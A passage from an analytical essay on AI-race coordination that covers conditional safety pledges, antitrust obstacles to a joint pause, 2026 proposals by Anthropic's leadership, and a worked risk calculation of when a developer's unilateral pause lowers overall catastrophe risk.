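Without the duty to stay stricter than the rival, standards could fall even below C's. Suppose B and C each promise only to match the weakest competitor, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 percentage points. B mistakes C's 80% for 75% and lowers its own safeguards to 75%. C then mistakes B's 75% for 70% and lowers its own to 70%. Each developer believes it is only matching the other. Outside checks of both could stop the decline.

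A promise to match the best rival has the opposite effect. If B and C had made one, they would both try to reach 99%. Anthropic's version applies only when the cost is similar or lower, so a company with less money or more demanding customers could stay at its current level. It also wouldn't make anyone match a pause, which can cost the leader and its followers very different amounts.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

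A developer can avoid both the decline and the risk of going first by signing a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. The three developers could each pledge to block at least 95% of dangerous requests once all three have signed. The standard is a fixed number, so C can't lower it by being careless. If C refuses to sign, the pledge doesn't take effect, so A and B lose nothing.

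In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer has no reason to delay signing a pledge that takes effect only if its rival signs too. It earns 10 if both sign and 1 otherwise, because without both signatures the pledge never takes effect and both race. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, provided that both developers can check compliance and punish a breach.

With more developers, the number of signatures required matters. In the earlier pollution game, five players earn 4 each if everyone pollutes. If four stop, they earn 6 each, but any one of them could earn 10 by polluting again. Suppose those four have signed a pledge that applies only while at least four players take part. If one leaves, the pledge ends, everyone pollutes, and the player who left earns 4 instead of 6, so each of the four does better by staying.

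The fifth player still earns 12 by refusing to join. Requiring all five signatures would remove that advantage and bring everyone's earnings to 8, but it would also let any one player block the pledge or demand something in return for signing. In AI, requiring only some developers to sign is safe only if those outside the pledge can't cause a catastrophe or take the whole market by themselves.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had this kind of threshold. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty could still take effect, but only if Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The threshold allowed the treaty to take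 effect without the United States, but it gave Russia considerable bargaining power.

Anthropic has come close to offering such a pledge. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), it said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic didn't list the companies that would have to join. It also said that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A pledge that named the companies and set those rules would show which of them were unwilling to sign.

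A developer can combine these forms by promising unconditionally to keep the safeguards it could maintain even if nobody followed, and signing a threshold pledge for anything that would make it lose its place among the leaders. Version 3.0 has roughly this structure. Its main weaknesses are that Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold, and that nobody else has agreed to them.

### Why developers don't simply agree

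American competition law is one obstacle to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

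The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which outsiders test leading models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test still stops another's product.

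Commitment, notification, checks and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they are also evidence of an agreement. A threshold pledge would probably have the same problem, since its purpose is to bind competitors together.

Arguing that the pause was necessary for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who aren't customers. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, and state governments and private parties can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

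No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so competition law may be less of an obstacle than companies fear. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favorable answer wouldn't protect them from other lawsuits, but a company that cites competition law without having asked has a weak reason for not cooperating.

Verification is another obstacle, because a rival needs to know that training has stopped everywhere, including in data centres it doesn't know about. Embedded evaluators could check the companies that admit them, but a pledge covering several countries would need evaluators that every government involved trusts.

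Rivals abroad also have reason to doubt an American company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while the United States continues to restrict exports of advanced technology to it. To China, that could look like an offer to slow down while staying behind.

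### The open letter and the call for legislation

A 2023 open letter asked every developer to pause training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a more modest letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but didn't ask any company to stop first.

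The government had already shown that it could hold companies back. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions did not depend on any promise from the companies, but the government imposed them case by case, under few published rules, so a developer could not tell whether its rivals would face the same treatment.

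Amodei's proposals have become more demanding as the technology has advanced. Anthropic at first supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. It backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says the company feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the most important risks.

In September 2026 he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

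In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- assessments of the risks of AI models
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace at the frontier.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the tests. The law would also block developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the Associated Press. Anthropic had itself promised to do something very similar in 2023. The blogger thezvi notes that Amodei describes the five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws.

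A law would solve several problems that a promise can't. It would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, so nobody would have to go first, and its standard wouldn't fall if one company ignored it. Felstead adds that obeying a legal requirement is plainly not a conspiracy between competitors. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, though it could give the US government something to offer in negotiations.

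Such a law didn't look likely to pass soon. According to Alberto, Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House accord that followed set no limit on speed. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay partly addresses that criticism, but until a legislature acts, whether Anthropic's conditions are met depends on rivals that have not accepted them.

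## How can a developer weigh a particular act of restraint?

Until a law or an agreement binds its rivals, a developer has to judge for itself whether a particular pause would lower the overall risk. A short calculation can show which facts the decision depends on, and how wrong the developer would have to be about them for the answer to change. The main example below uses invented numbers.

### If nobody follows

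Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival are racing to build the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The careful developer has a chance *q* of being first. The risk of catastrophe is *a* if it is first and *b* if the rival is, so the care gap is *b* − *a*. Without a pause, the total risk is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A pause lowers the developer's chance of being first by *d*. It also gives the developer time for safety work, which lowers the risk from its own AI by *g*. If the rival carries on as before, the total risk becomes

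(*q* − *d*)(*a* − *g*) + (1 − *q* + *d*)*b*.

Subtracting the old risk from the new one leaves

*d*(*b* − *a*) − (*q* − *d*)*g*.

The first term is the harm from making the less careful rival more likely to win. The second is the benefit of the safety work, which counts only if the developer still gets there first. If nobody follows, the pause therefore lowers the total risk only if

(*q* − *d*)*g* > *d*(*b* − *a*).

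Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of being first (*q*), and the risk is 20% if its AI is first (*a*) and 35% if the rival's is (*b*). The total risk is then 26%. Suppose also that a pause for safety work lowers the developer's chance of being first to 40% and the risk from its AI to 17%. The total risk rises to 0.4 × 17% + 0.6 × 35%, or 27.8%, because the rival's better chance of winning adds 3 percentage points and the safety work removes only 1.2.

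*Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, where a leading country restrains its own companies while a follower races. A monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. So does a mandatory wait before companies use new models for research, which is one of the rules Amodei proposes. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

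### If the rival follows

Now suppose the rival pauses for just as long. The developer's chance of being first stays at 60%, and the risk from its AI again falls to 17%. The rival uses the time too, which lowers the risk from its AI to 30%. The total risk falls to 0.6 × 17% + 0.4 × 30%, or 22.2%.

So the pause lowers the risk by 3.8 points if the rival follows and raises it by 1.8 points if it doesn't. The pause is worth making if the chance of being followed is above

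1.8 / (1.8 + 3.8) = 1.8/5.6, or about 32%.

A developer can therefore have good reason to pause even if it thinks its rival probably won't follow.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a similar example with two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With these numbers, a country that was sure to win if it rushed would lower the risk by holding back whenever the rival was more than 20% likely to hold back too. It would want better odds of the rival holding back if it also cared which country ended up in charge.

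### Changing one input at a time

In the table, the rival's risk falls by 5 points whenever it follows the developer in pausing. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to follow for the pause to be worthwhile.

| Change to the example | Risk without a pause | Risk if nobody follows | Risk if the rival follows | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 32% |
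| *b* is 25% | 22% | 21.8% | 18.2% | Helps even alone |
| *b* is 45% | 30% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 50% |
| *d* is 5 points | 26% | 25.1% | 22.2% | Helps even alone |
| *d* is 30 points | 26% | 29.6% | 22.2% | 49% |
| *g* is 1 point | 26% | 28.6% | 23.4% | 50% |
| *g* is 6 points | 26% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 10% |
| *q* is 40% | 29% | 31.4% | 24.8% | 36% |
| *q* is 80% | 23% | 24.2% | 19.6% | 26% |

The care gap and the lead the developer gives up matter as much as the chance that the rival follows. If the care gap is below 6 points, or the pause lowers the developer's chance of being first by less than 10 points, the pause helps whatever the rival does. The developer's original chance of winning matters much less.

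Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", where a developer slows down without falling behind, and dropping out of the race. Burning a lead keeps *d* small. A developer that drops out gives up its whole chance of being first, so the total risk rises to the rival's 35%. To bring the total below the original 26%, it would then have to cut the rival's risk by more than 9 percentage points, for example by publishing safety research.

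### Where the estimates come from, and who makes them

The company that has to estimate these inputs has a financial stake in the answer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fierce competition may distort how companies weigh the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly.

A developer can estimate how much of its lead it would lose by comparing its released models with its rivals', but it also has to guess how quickly they would catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, because it gets most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Even distant rivals matter in a long pause, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about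 every eight months, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years.

The developer then has to estimate how much a delay would lower its chance of winning. If a head start matters as much as Gan assumes, a delay of about eleven months would lower a 60% chance by 20 points, and a delay of almost three months would lower it by 5. But if customers and investors quickly abandon whoever falls behind, a much shorter delay could do the same damage. Sales staff see lost customers immediately, so they are likely to overestimate the damage. But a company about to sell shares has an incentive to exaggerate its lead, which makes a pause look less damaging than it is.

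The benefit of the safety work is even harder to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Gan assumes a rate at which two months of safety research would cut a 20% risk to about 17%, but derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could cut a 75% risk to about 40%. A developer can at least list the work it would do during the pause and ask which dangers that work would remove. Its safety researchers may overestimate what their own projects would achieve, and the teams whose work has to stop may underestimate it.

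Under Gan's assumptions for both inputs, a six-week pause would lower the developer's chance of being first by 2.7 percentage points and the risk from its AI by 2.2 points. In the example, the total risk would fall from 26% to 25.2% even if no other developer paused. If the research were half as productive and the race four times as sensitive to delay, the same pause would raise the total risk to 27.1%. Nobody knows which set of assumptions is closer to the truth.

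The care gap is the difference between two guesses, so it is less certain than either. If *a* is between 10% and 30% and *b* is between 25% and 45%, the rival could be anywhere from 35 points less safe to 5 points safer. Outside checks of both companies would narrow the range.

This is also where self-interest probably does the most harm. In a discussion of *When AI builds itself*, one commenter suspects that money and power have made Anthropic's founders more willing to believe that the company should stay ahead. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a researcher joining the company admits that owning its shares creates "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Fear can distort the estimate too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control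 of AI.

To judge how likely rivals are to follow its restraint, a developer can look at past cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who agreed on precautions for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It concludes that commercial rivals rarely hold back. AI developers' own record is too short to give a reliable figure. Even if rivals had followed none of the five pauses and delays before November 2026, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing that result if the true chance of being followed each time were 32%.

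A developer that wants to continue has an incentive to be pessimistic about its rivals, because their refusal to slow down excuses its own. Carlsmith adds that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling. A leader that wants everyone to slow down may instead be too optimistic about its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would have helped Anthropic stay ahead.

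### Checking the estimates

Having outsiders make the estimates can reduce these biases. The AI Futures Project proposes that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The project considers this the best form of regulation but warns that it needs preparation and may be hard to do competently. A developer could start sooner by asking several assessors for separate estimates and publishing the range.

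The assessors need to be independent of the company's money as well as its management. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the concern that people at Anthropic will soon be funding organisations that are supposed to oversee it. People inside the company who estimate its risks could avoid owning its shares. A commenter on the researcher's post about joining Anthropic calls this a basic precaution, because evaluators shouldn't lose a fortune if they find that further training is unsafe.

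A developer can also check what happens if it is wrong about which company is more careful. Suppose its own AI carries the 35% risk and the rival's carries the 20% risk. With the other inputs unchanged, pausing alone would lower the total risk from 29% to 24.8%, a fall of 4.2 points. If the developer is right about who is more careful, pausing alone raises the risk by 1.8 points. So if it sees more than a 30% chance that it has mixed up the two, it should pause even if it is certain that nobody will follow.

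The rival may also think it is the careful one. An outsider who knew only that each company put its own risk at 20% and the other's at 35% might assign both the average, 27.5%. Neither company would then count as more careful, and a pause by either would help.

A developer can also ask what it would want a rival to do in the same position. Carlsmith mentions developers that drop out because they hope everyone in their position would, even if they don't expect it. The question is useful even to a developer that wouldn't go that far. If it would reject a rival's claim to be too careful to pause, it should ask what better evidence it has for its own claim.

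### What the calculation leaves out

With several rivals, the effect of a pause depends on who gains from it. Suppose the 35% risk is the average of two equally strong rivals, one at 20% and the other at 50%. If the 20 points the developer gives up all go to the careful rival, the total risk falls from 26% to 24.8%. If they all go to the careless one, it rises to 30.8%. A developer therefore needs to know which rivals are close behind it, not just how careful its rivals are on average.

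A rival may also follow only partway. If it goes halfway, the developer's chance of being first falls to 50%, the rival's risk falls to 32.5%, and the total risk is about 24.8%. In this example, the pause lowers the total risk as long as the rival goes more than about 30% of the way.

A pause could also change the law. If a law would cut the total risk by 10 percentage points, a pause that made the law 18 percentage points more likely would cancel out the 1.8-point increase in risk from pausing alone. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario, describes a lone pause as a warning that could have this effect. A reader's comment suggests the warning would be persuasive if the company first tried every fix it had, then explained why neither it nor anyone else could build the next model safely.

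Developers make these decisions repeatedly, and a rival that follows once may be easier to persuade next time. The calculation also ignores harms short of catastrophe, such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, which could determine whether a pause is worthwhile when it barely changes the risk of catastrophe. And it treats all safe outcomes as equally good. Carlsmith worries that restraint could help authoritarian states overtake democracies, or that a badly executed pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

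Finally, a delay postpones the benefits of AI. Carlsmith considers an extreme case in which safe superintelligence would end death and all other threats to humanity. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending partly on how much weight one gives future generations.

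If a pause delayed these benefits for everyone by three months, the loss would be about 0.2 points at a death rate of 0.75% a year. That would cancel the gain from pausing alone when *b* is 25%, but not the larger gain when *d* is 5 points. Carlsmith notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a higher death rate of 2.5% a year, which would raise the loss to about 0.6 points. But if rivals don't pause too, they will provide most of the benefits almost as soon as if no one had paused.

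### A small first step

A developer can learn how a rival is likely to respond before it risks much of its lead. Suppose it thinks its rival has a 25% chance of following a pause. That is below the 32% it needs, so it shouldn't pause yet. But it could take a smaller step that raises the total risk by 0.1 points. Suppose a rival that would follow a pause would match this step 80% of the time, and one that wouldn't would match it 20% of the time.

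If the rival matches the first step, the chance that it would follow a pause rises from 25% to 57%, and the developer should go ahead with the pause. If the rival doesn't match it, the chance falls to 8%, and the developer should not pause. The rival matches the step 35% of the time, and in those cases the pause lowers the risk by an average of 1.4 points. The whole plan lowers the expected risk by about 0.4 points, after counting the risk the first step adds.

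Rivals can respond to an act of restraint only if they can see it. The restraint should also be easy to reverse, so that the developer can end it without having lost much if rivals ignore it.

But a step is a poor test if it is too easy to match. If an uncooperative rival would match it 60% of the time, perhaps for the publicity, a match raises the chance that the rival would follow a pause to only 31%, which is still too low to justify a pause. OpenAI's quick promise to admit embedded evaluators is therefore weak evidence that it would match a pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one would be a better test if evaluators confirmed it publicly, because a rival would have to slow its own research to match it.
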